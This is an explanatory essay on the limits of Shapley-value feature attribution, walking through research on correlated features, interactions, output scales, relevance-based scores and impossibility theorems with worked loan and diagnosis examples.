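To find out which features matter overall, not just for one applicant, analysts often average the absolute SHAP scores over all rows. SAGE, a method by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, instead computes Shapley values for a game in which $v(S)$ is the amount by which the features in $S$ reduce the prediction error.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Feature Importance* (2023) compares this kind of Shapley value with a much simpler measure called LOCO ("leave out covariates"). LOCO is how much the squared error grows when the analyst removes one feature and refits the model. Their Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO over all the smaller models that contain the feature.

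They test both measures on an outcome that is a weighted sum of features plus noise. The table shows their four cases for ten features, each with a variance of 1. Every feature in the formula has a weight of 1, and "identical" means all ten features are always equal.

| Features in the formula | Relation between features | LOCO for the first feature | Shapley value for the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
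| Only the first | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | Identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| The other nine | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |

In the second row the first feature produces the whole outcome, yet LOCO gives it nothing and the Shapley value gives it a tenth of the credit. In the last row it has no role in the formula but gets a Shapley value of 8.1. (The paper prints a formula for this case that would give 100, because it doesn't divide the total among the features.)

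These cases are less damaging to the Shapley value than they look, because when ten features are always equal, no amount of data could show which of them belongs in the formula. But the same distortion occurs at lower correlations, where the data can show this. Suppose the outcome is $5W$ plus noise, and another feature has a correlation of 0.9 with $W$ but no effect of its own. If both features have a variance of 1, the correlation lowers LOCO for $W$ from 25 to 4.75. The Shapley value assigns 14.9 to $W$ and 10.1 to the irrelevant feature.

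Other statisticians had recommended the Shapley value for correlated features because it shares credit among them, while LOCO can give all of them zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that it shares the credit but doubt that this solves the problem. They also object to the axioms more generally. The Shapley value averages over every smaller model, most of which predict badly, so it isn't clear why anyone should care how a feature performs in them. The efficiency axiom requires importance to add up, which seems unnatural when features interact. A Shapley value also has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO value is the increase in error from dropping the feature.

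They propose three axioms of their own:

- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is zero if and only if the best prediction of the outcome doesn't depend on it.
- Correlation-free: importance may depend on how the feature varies and on how the other features vary, but not on how they vary together.
- Linear agreement: if the best prediction is a weighted sum, each feature's importance is its squared weight.

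The third axiom requires features to be measured on a common scale. The bank's model subtracts 3 points per thousand dollars of debt, so the squared weight is 9. If the bank recorded debt in dollars, the weight would be −0.003 and debt would seem almost unimportant.

A measure called decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three axioms. It is the value LOCO would have had if the feature had been independent of the others. Computing it requires evaluating the model on combinations of values that rarely or never occur, which brings back the problem of inputs outside the data. In one of their simulations, a second feature was roughly three times the square of $W$, so most combinations of the two never occurred, and decorrelated LOCO came out far too low. They call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend a compromise, which is to divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other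 features can't predict. In the example with $W$, that part is 0.19, and $4.75/0.19$ gives back 25.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a single "minimal axiom", under which a feature has zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The paper rejects the idea that importance should always ignore correlation. For example, a house's floor area and its number of rooms carry much of the same information, so an analyst who wants to know what each one contributes on its own may well want to discount both.

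The conditional version of SAGE fails this test, because an irrelevant feature gets credit for predicting a relevant one. The marginal version and permutation importance both pass, because the best possible predictor doesn't use a feature that adds nothing, so replacing that feature's values doesn't affect its predictions. This proof applies to an ideal predictor; for a trained model, Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that its reliance on useless features fades as the data grow. A finite sample may not be enough, since Hooker and Mentch's forests responded to an irrelevant feature wherever training rows were scarce.

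Their own experiments gave better results. They simulated 5,000 rows with ten features, trained gradient-boosted trees and repeated this at least 50 times. Every measure that satisfies the axiom in theory gave an irrelevant feature an importance of about zero, while conditional SAGE did not. The results were the same for the year in a data set on bicycle rentals, although nobody knows for certain that the year is irrelevant there. As a better check, they added an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect, and again got the same results.

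The minimal axiom also has a problem with duplicated features. If B and C are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both must get zero even if the outcome depends only on them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates first.

### Choosing which features to keep

Some analysts rank features by Shapley value and keep the top few, but this can keep features they don't need. In the quiz team example from the start, Ben gets 2 of the 5 dollars, even though the smallest team that wins 5 dollars is Adam alone.

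Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, describe a similar game about a shared taxi and another in which choosing players by Shapley value gives the wrong team. In the second game, player 1 earns nothing alone but knows a secret that raises any team's earnings to 10. Players 2 and 3 earn 7, alone or together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so an analyst who keeps the top two players gets a team that earns 7, while player 1 with either of the others would earn 10.

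Correlation produces such mistakes in realistic data. In one simulation, the outcome was the sum of three independent features plus noise. A fourth feature, $Z$, was the same sum plus separate noise, so it added nothing once the other three were known. Dividing R-squared with the Shapley value gave $Z$ 0.26 and each real cause 0.16. Average absolute SHAP scores for a model trained on a million rows also put $Z$ first, at 1.4 against 1.1.

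An analyst who kept the top three features would therefore keep $Z$ and drop one of the causes. The three causes together explain 75% of the variation in the outcome, but replacing one of them with $Z$ lowers this to 62.5%.

SAGE ranked the features correctly in this simulation, giving $Z$ a 1 and each cause a 4. It also did well in a second experiment with a redundant feature, but in a version of the secret-holder game it ranked player 1 last, as SHAP did. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms don't guarantee a good selection and that the result depends on how the analyst sets up the game. The efficiency axiom can even hinder selection. If the analyst's measure of quality penalizes large models, the best subset may be worth more than the full set, but the scores still add up to the full set's value.

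*MinShap* (2026) treats attribution and selection as separate questions. To find redundant features, it takes the minimum of a feature's marginal contributions instead of their average. In the quiz, the minimum is 1 for Adam and 0 for Ben and Carl, so only Adam stays. If B and C are exact copies, the minimum is 0 for both, so an analyst who dropped every feature with a minimum of 0 would lose all the information they carry.

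### The Bank of England staff simulation

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, examines how much correlation it takes to distort a ranking. They used two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in the first data set. In the second, the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20 and some pairs were more strongly correlated, which they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

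They trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each data set, then ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods, including permutation importance. They compared each ranking with the order of the true weights using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

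With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that popular explanation methods become unreliable once features are even mildly correlated.

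That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment compared the rankings with the process that generated the data and not with the models. A ranking can disagree with the true weights because the explanation misdescribes the model, or because the model learned something else and the explanation describes it correctly.

The linear regression is the best case for telling these apart because, once it is fitted, correlation between the features doesn't affect its marginal scores. If SHAP with the marginal value function still ranked the features wrongly, something other than correlation must have caused the error.

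One candidate is error in the fitted weights. If a feature has a variance of 1, the standard error of its weight is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,(1-R_j^2)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ the number of rows and $R_j^2$ the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. With 50,000 rows and $\sigma=1$, the standard error is 0.004 for an independent feature and 0.014 if the others explain 90% of its variance. Errors that small would rarely change the order unless the true weights were very close together. If the others explain 99.9%, the standard error is 0.14, which could easily reshuffle the list.

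A median correlation of 0.20 doesn't rule this out. Suppose all 50 features were random mixtures of about eleven underlying factors, plus a little noise of their own. Pairs of features would typically have an absolute correlation of around 0.2, but any 49 of them would together predict the remaining one almost perfectly, so the regression could hardly separate the features' effects.

The features' scales could also explain the drop. A feature with a small weight but a wide spread can move predictions more than one with a large weight and a narrow spread, and SHAP would rank it higher. If the procedure that made the features correlated also gave them unequal spreads, SHAP's ranking would differ from the order of the weights without being wrong. The software may also have used a conditional version of SHAP, which does move credit between correlated features. Cickovic and Serafino don't report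 the noise level, the scales or the version of SHAP, so readers can't tell which explanation applies.

Their chart also covers only the top ten features, and with so few items, one misplaced feature can sharply lower a rank correlation. If the most important feature drops to tenth place while the other nine keep their order, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.45.

Independent evidence suggests that the random forest itself gets worse as features become more correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman trained forests on an outcome that rose by 5 for each unit of one feature and fell by 2 for each unit of twenty others. As they raised the correlation between features from 0.1 to 0.9, the forest's estimate of the first feature's effect became increasingly biased, so even an accurate explanation of such a forest would disagree with the true weights. They reduced the bias by fitting a linear regression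 first and training the forest only on what the regression left unexplained.

Comparing the SHAP rankings with the linear regression's fitted weights, with all features on the same scale, would show how much of the drop comes from the explanations. This matters a great deal to a bank that wants to check what its model does. But the simulation is a fair warning for an analyst who uses the ranking to learn what makes borrowers default, because the ranking would be misleading wherever the drop comes from.

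## Do the problems disappear when features are independent?

Several of the problems disappear when features are independent. The marginal and conditional value functions are then identical, a feature that the model ignores gets a Shapley value of zero, and mixing values from different rows doesn't create impossible combinations. But features can still interact inside the model, and the analyst still has to choose which output to explain and what to compare it with.

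### Products and other interactions

Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with a mean of zero. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so the last feature added gets credit for the whole output. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the possible orders, so all the features get the same score, $f(x)/d$, whatever their individual values.

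With two features and the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and both features score 0.5. At (10, −0.1) both score −0.5, although the first feature hasn't changed. The model $0.05x_1+5x_2$ gives the same output and scores at (10, 0.1), but its features contribute separately. A reader can't tell from the scores which model produced them.

The axioms allow no other scores for the product. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the whole output, even though neither feature changes the expected output on its own. Symmetry requires the scores to be equal, because each feature adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the coalition containing only the other feature.

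Additivity extends the equal split to every model that contains a product. Take $f=3x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, again with independent features that average zero, and the input (1, 1). The output is 5, of which 3 comes from the first feature alone, 1 from the second alone and 1 from the product. The Shapley value splits the product's contribution equally, giving scores of 3.5 and 1.5. Someone might prefer to split it 3 to 1, in proportion to the separate contributions, giving 3.75 and 1.25. That split satisfies efficiency but violates additivity, because a feature's share of the product would then depend on what else is in the model.

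The general rule is similar. With independent features, any model's output is the average prediction plus a term $f_T(x_T)$ for each group $T$ of features, which is the part that the group accounts for jointly and no smaller group does. The scores are then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|}.$$

A feature gets all of its own term, half of every term it shares with one other feature, a third of every three-way term it belongs to, and so on.

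The scores at (10, 0.1) are equal because both features have mean zero. If both average 1 instead, the scores are +4.95 and −4.95, which seems reasonable because the first value is far above its mean and the second is below. The product of centered features is an extreme case because its whole output is one joint term. For most models, the equal split affects only part of the output.

Game theorists had doubts about additivity long before anyone applied it to models. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. The axiom is questionable because the sum of two unrelated games has no obvious meaning. The sum of two models sometimes does, for example in an ensemble that adds the outputs of many decision trees.

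But additivity makes the scores informative for a linear model. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies all the other axioms by giving dummy players nothing and dividing the total equally among everyone else. For the loan applicant rated 6 points below average, this rule would replace the scores of +30, −24 and −12 with −2 for each feature. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as the equal-shares rule is for linear ones. That conclusion is fair for a pure product but too strong for a model with only modest interactions.

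### The scale of the output

Whether features interact also depends on the scale we use for the output. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always positive and whose base-10 logarithms average zero. The logarithm of the output is the sum of the features' logarithms, so on that scale the scores for the input (10, 0.1) are +1 and −1.

Analysts routinely face this choice with classifiers. A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay may produce a probability $p$, which the bank may turn into a decision by approving everyone above a threshold. Many models first calculate the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.2 for 90%. Higher log-odds always mean a higher probability, so we might expect a feature's score to have the same sign on both scales.

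The problems may remain, because even in a model with one feature, the sign of the Shapley value can depend on whether the output is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. Suppose the feature is a credit grade with three equally common values, for which the model predicts repayment with probabilities of 10%, 90% and 99.99%. For an applicant with the middle grade, the probability is 90% and the average is about 67%, so the grade's Shapley value is +0.23. The applicant's log-odds are 2.20 and the average is 3.07, so on that scale the value is −0.87. The log-odds scale stretches the gap between 90% and 99.99%, which pulls the average above the applicant's log-odds.

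With two features, the ranking of the features can change as well. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied models whose log-odds are a weighted sum of two independent, normally distributed features. On the log-odds scale, each feature's score is its weight times its distance from its mean. For the probability or the decision, a feature's score also depends on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary.

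In their credit example, both features have a weight of 1 and a mean of 0, and the bank approves an applicant if the log-odds are at least 0. The applicant has a value of 0.1 on each feature. The first feature varies widely, while the second rarely moves the log-odds by more than 0.1. Once we know the first value, approval is almost certain, because the second is unlikely to cancel it. If we know only the second value, approval is still uncertain, because the first could easily outweigh it. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, the features' Shapley values are 0.1 each for the log-odds, but 0.48 and 0.02 for the decision.

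Kumar and Chandran then simulated a million applicants for each of several models and counted how often the scales disagreed. Here are their results when the average log-odds are zero and one feature varies twice as much as the other.

| Standard deviations | Sign differs, log-odds and probability | Sign differs, probability and decision | Top feature differs, log-odds and probability | Top feature differs, probability and decision |
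|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.0% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.5% | 17.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.3% | 0.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

When the log-odds hardly vary, the curve that converts them to probabilities is nearly straight, so the log-odds and probability scores agree. When the log-odds vary enormously, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, and explaining the probability is much like explaining the decision. The middle row is closer to an ordinary model. If its average log-odds are 1 instead of 0, the two sets of scores disagree in sign in 10.7% of cases and on the top feature in 5.5%.

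Decision scores are also unstable near the threshold. They must add up to the decision minus the average decision, so their sum jumps by 1 when a tiny change in an applicant turns a rejection into an approval.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the bank uses, which is the decision when it approves or rejects applicants and the probability when it estimates how many borrowers will default. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but a reader who sees a score without its scale can't be sure the score would have the same sign on another scale.

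### Equal treatment and unequal scores

A feature's score depends on its mean even when the features are independent and the model only adds them up. Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's salary and rental income, which are independent and average $40,000 and $5,000 across applicants. For an applicant who receives $30,000 from each, the scores are −10,000 for salary and +25,000 for rental income, although every dollar counts the same in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi would count this as a failure of symmetry, while Janzing and colleagues would expect it because the rental income is farther from its mean.

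Janzing and colleagues also point out that the symmetry axiom doesn't apply, because the game is not symmetric. If we know only the salary, we expect a total of 35,000, but if we know only the rent, we expect 70,000.

A reader who wants to check whether the bank favors one kind of income needs a different baseline, such as zero for both, which gives each a score of 30,000. In Kumar and Chandran's credit example, however, the two features had the same value, weight and mean, so distance from the mean doesn't explain their unequal scores. One scored more than twenty times as much as the other because it varied more.

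### Features that a prediction doesn't need

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), who explain predictions with formal logic, raise another objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They argue that Shapley values can rank a feature that a prediction doesn't need above the features that guarantee it. Their argument relies on three definitions.

- A set $S$ of features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. In symbols, $f(x')=f(x)$ for every possible input $x'$ with $x'_S=x_S$.
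- A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when we remove any of its features.
- A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

A feature can be irrelevant to a particular prediction even if the model uses it. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if at least one of four binary features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the fourth feature alone guarantees the output, so the other three are irrelevant. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first feature is the relevant one.

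Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give another reason to take relevance seriously. The smallest sets of features whose change can alter a prediction never contain an irrelevant feature, so irrelevant features are needed neither to keep a prediction nor to change it.

Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four binary features. It returns 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the other three features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$, because the output stays at 0 as long as these three are 0. The first feature is therefore irrelevant.

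The Shapley values are computed under the assumption that all 16 possible inputs are equally likely, which makes the features independent. The three features other than $x_1$ are interchangeable, so a coalition's value depends only on whether it contains $x_1$ and how many of the other three it contains.

| Number of the other three features present | Expected output without $x_1$ | Expected output with $x_1$ | $x_1$ adds |
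|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first feature is equally likely to be added first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The four scores must add up to −3/16, so the other three are about −0.120 each. The first feature therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

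The ranking depends on the assumed distribution. If $x_1$, the irrelevant feature, were 0 for 90% of the population, it would score 0.034 and the others −0.124 each. It would then rank last in magnitude, but its score would still not be zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. For 61.7% of the functions, at least one input gave some irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened for about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature outranked every other feature, as in the example, for only 0.16%.

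Most of these functions don't resemble trained models, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees, one that diagnoses a disease and one that judges whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of the possible inputs to the first tree and about 17% of those to the second. These percentages count every possible input equally, however rare it might be among real patients or fruit.

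### Relevant features that score zero

A relevant feature can also score exactly zero. Huang and Marques-Silva's simplest example is a classifier with two binary features. It returns 3 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it returns 4 when $x_2=1$ and 0 when $x_2=0$. For the input (1, 1), the first feature scores zero even though it alone guarantees the output of 3, which makes the second feature irrelevant.

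With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 2.5. It is 3 if we know only the first feature and 3.5 if we know only the second. The first feature therefore adds 0.5 if we learn it first and subtracts 0.5 if we learn it second, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. The second feature adds 1 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so its score is 0.5.

One weakness of this example is that 0, 3 and 4 are class labels, and averaging labels makes little sense. An analyst would normally explain the probability of the predicted class. If we replace the output with 1 for class 3 and 0 for the other classes, the first feature scores 0.5 and the second scores 0, which agrees with the logic.

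But the reversal also occurs in models that predict real quantities. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a regression model whose two features are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. Its output equals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is at least 0.5, and otherwise depends only on $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the first feature fixes the output at 1 but scores 0, while the second scores 0.5. They also construct a version with the same scores whose output has no jumps.

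### Scores based on sufficiency

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2025 they had a narrower diagnosis. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, blame the value function, which averages the model's output, and keep Shapley's formula. They replace the average with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

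The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter matters if their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, a feature gets credit when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it always scores zero, while a relevant feature always scores more than zero. The choice of class labels no longer affects the scores either, because sufficiency depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

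In the four-feature tree, the corrected scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for each of the others. In the two-feature classifier, they are 1 and 0.

An exact test of sufficiency has to consider every possible input, which is rarely feasible for a large model. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, instead uses a sample of inputs with the model's predictions. It accepts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. It then estimates the Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

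The result depends on which rows are in the sample. In an example from Marques-Silva's 2026 talk, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the model returns 1. The sample contains four rows with output 0: (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2,x_4\}$, because none of these rows has $x_1=1$ or $x_2=x_4=1$. The corrected scores are 2/3 for $x_1$, 1/6 each for $x_2$ and $x_4$, and 0 for $x_3$.

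Now suppose the sample includes one more row, (0, 1, 0, 1), with an output of 0. The set $\{x_2,x_4\}$ is no longer sufficient without $x_3$, so $x_3$, which was irrelevant before, becomes relevant. The scores change to 3/4 for $x_1$ and 1/12 for each of the other features.

If features are continuous and no two rows share a value for any of them, each feature looks sufficient on its own and all the scores are equal, as with the row-deletion procedure for conditional scores. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé avoid this by treating nearby values as equal, but the scores then depend on the cutoff for "nearby".

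Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. That is accurate for the digits, where agreement averaged 0, but not for the iris flower data, where it averaged 0.84. Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, since the two use different value functions.

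### Two different questions

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that relevance and average contribution measure different things, so they needn't agree. They doubt that any interpretation of the scores could avoid misleading people when a decisive feature gets zero and an unnecessary one gets the highest score. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the axioms ensure the scores will reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output.

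The two-feature classifier refutes that claim, because the first feature has two effects on the expected output that cancel out. But the scores still have a meaning, since each one measures how much the expected output changes, on average, when we learn that feature's value as the features are revealed in a random order. Létoffé and colleagues define a misleading score as one that disagrees with relevance, so their examples can't show that relevance is what a reader should want to know.

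For one patient, the disease tree predicts the disease, and it would do the same for anyone in the same age group who either lives in the same residential zone or is not vomiting. Those three features are relevant, and their ordinary Shapley values are 0.357 for age group and 0.045 each for residential zone and vomiting. The patient also has no petechiae (small red spots on the skin), a feature that is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of −0.143.

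Petechiae alone would have been enough for the tree to predict the disease, so their absence makes the disease less likely on average. The negative score is therefore useful to a doctor who wants to know what evidence counted against the diagnosis. But the critique is right about a second use, which is common. If the doctor ranked the features by absolute score to find out what the prediction rests on, petechiae would wrongly come second, ahead of zone and vomiting.

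The corrected scores for this patient are 2/3 for age, 1/6 each for zone and vomiting, and 0 for petechiae. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no score can be negative, and the scores can't show that any feature counted against the diagnosis.

They are also not very informative about the bank's linear model. To guarantee a rating of exactly 554, we have to fix income, debt and years in the job, so all three get a score of 1/3 instead of +30, −24 and −12. For numerical predictions, Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst choose how much the output must differ to count as changed, but the scores then also depend on that choice.

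The method also gives no weight to how common an input is. A feature that could change the prediction only through one extremely rare value still counts as relevant when the analyst tests every possible input. This suits someone who needs a guarantee, such as an engineer checking a safety system, but that person could use the minimal sufficient sets directly. For the patient, "age and zone" or "age and vomiting" is a more useful answer than 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

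## Can the scores tell us what happens if an input changes?

A loan applicant who sees a score of −24 for debt will probably want to know whether paying some of it off would help. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature to show that a score may not answer such a question. The model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person with $x=1$ gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, because $(x-1)^2$ averages 2. Since $x$ is the only feature, efficiency requires its score to be $2-0=+2$.

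The output is highest at $x=1$, this person's value, and falls to 1.75 if $x$ rises to 1.5 or drops to 0.5. The person might wrongly expect a higher value to help, because their value is above average and their score is positive.

The same reasoning would be sound for a linear model. The bank's linear model gave one applicant a score of −12 for having spent 2 years in their job, when the average was 5. Dividing that score by the distance from the mean, −3, gives +4, which is how much each additional year adds to the model's output. The sign alone is still a poor guide, because the score is negative even though more years would raise the output. On the curve, the same division gives +2 per unit at $x=1$, but the actual slope there is zero.

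On this curve, someone who raises $x$ when the score is positive and lowers it when the score is negative would move in the wrong direction for 49% of the population, hardly better than a coin toss. Dividing the score by the distance from the mean first reduces this to 31%.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, give an example in which the population also matters. The model is $x_1-x_2^2$, and a customer with the values (16, 4) wants a low prediction, as they would for an insurance premium. If the second feature is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, it scores −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, it scores +12. In both cases the slope at the customer's value is −8, so raising the feature lowers the prediction. Vo and colleagues conclude that the customer can't work out what to do from the score. That is right if the customer sees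 only the score. A customer who also knew the feature's population average, 3.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, could divide the score by 4 minus that average. This gives −6 and −12, which at least have the correct sign.

### Comparing with a better outcome

Kumar and colleagues point out that scores comparing the applicant with someone who got the loan still don't correspond to any particular action, because each score averages the effects of several different changes.

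Suppose an applicant has too low an income and too much debt, and the baseline is a successful applicant with neither problem. One bank approves people only if their income and debt are both acceptable. Another approves people if at least one is acceptable. Both banks reject this applicant. With approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0, income and debt each score −1/2 at both banks. But raising income alone would secure the loan only at the second bank. Each −1/2 is the average of one change that turns approval into rejection and one that has no effect, and the score doesn't show which of them applies to the applicant.

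*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) instead starts from a change already chosen, such as from a rejected application to a particular approved one, and divides the change in output among the features that differ. It treats small steps in each feature's change as the players, as in the construction that links Baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients, so the division reflects how the model behaves between the two inputs. In one example, it gave a feature a larger share than an equal split would have, reallocating 7.4% of the total change. However, the analyst learns the size of the total change by running the model on both inputs, not from the scores.

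### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many questions about how a model behaves near an input, every way of reading the scores can do as badly as guessing.

With only one feature, efficiency fixes its score at $f(x)$ minus the average output over the reference data. Suppose a bank's rating depends only on income, and an applicant who earns 65 gets a rating of 600. A fifth of the reference applicants earn between 60 and 70, spread symmetrically around 65. Within that range, the rating may rise with income, stay flat or fall. Everywhere else, it has some constant value. The table shows the applicant's score for income in nine such models.

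| Rating between 60 and 70 | 550 elsewhere | 600 elsewhere | 650 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2 points per thousand | +40 | 0 | −40 |
| Stays at 600 | +40 | 0 | −40 |
| Falls by 2 points per thousand | +40 | 0 | −40 |

If the rating elsewhere is 550, the average is $0.2\times600+0.8\times550=560$, so the score is +40. This holds in all three rows because the ratings between 60 and 70 average 600 in each. We can produce any score by changing the model's ratings far from the applicant while keeping its ratings near the applicant the same.

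Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about hypothesis tests. Someone sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near that input, for example that a slightly higher income would lower the rating (the null hypothesis) or raise it (the alternative). They may use any rule, including one with a random element. The rule's specificity is its probability of choosing the null hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of choosing the alternative when that is true. Both refer to the least favorable model for which the hypothesis in question holds. The theorem is that

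$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A person who ignored the scores and chose the alternative 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. No rule based on the scores can get a higher sum. In the table, choosing "raise" 70% of the time when the score is +40 is right 70% of the time for the rising model and 30% for the falling one.

The proof needs two assumptions. The reference data must include values outside the range in question, since otherwise the average could not be adjusted. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine various kinds of behavior near the input with various kinds farther away. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and note that neural networks easily qualify.

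### What "linear" means and which SHAP it covers

With several features, efficiency fixes only the sum of the scores, so the argument needs a second condition on the method. Bilodeau and colleagues call it linearity, but it is weaker than the usual axiom of that name because it applies only to models without interactions. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, then each feature must get the score it would get from its own function. Together with efficiency, this gives

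$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr].$$

Each feature then behaves like income in the table, and we can set its score separately by changing $f_j$ far from $x_j$.

The result holds even for additive models with independent features, which are the most favorable setting for Shapley values, so interactions and correlated features don't explain it. The models also don't have to be linear or free of interactions, because adding models to the class can't improve the worst case.

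The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP with the marginal value function. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP for future work. That version does not meet their linearity condition when features are correlated, but the theorem covers both versions when features are independent.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, for example in marginal SHAP, although *The Attribution Impossibility* describes the result as a proof that they "cannot coexist". The theorem limits what we can infer from scores that have both properties.

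### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks, recourse and detecting spurious features. Recourse means finding a change that would give a person a better outcome, which requires knowing whether to raise or lower a feature. A spurious feature happens to correlate with the outcome in the training data, but the model shouldn't rely on it. An example is a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Detecting whether the model relies on such a feature requires knowing whether the output changes when the feature does. In the table, distinguishing the rising row from the falling row is a recourse problem, and distinguishing either from the flat row is a spurious-feature problem.

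They also tested the scores on these tasks in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with three methods that aren't complete: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for inputs near the one being explained.

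The results are shown as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the score's cutoff varies. Guessing produces the diagonal, where sensitivity and specificity add to 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, and the simpler methods beat them in some comparisons. We should expect this for small changes, since the sign of the slope is by definition the direction in which a small enough change moves the output. Bilodeau and colleagues don't report the areas under the curves, so it is hard to say how large the differences were overall.

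In an average-case calculation for a simple class of models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The proof gives 28.6%, on the unstated assumption that the reference data have a mean of zero. The scores could therefore still give the right direction in up to 71% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss, which would make them a weak guide but not a worthless one.

### Does the worst case matter?

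One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, which isn't the model people deploy. Bilodeau and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their theory doesn't rule out that training gives networks enough structure for the scores to be useful.

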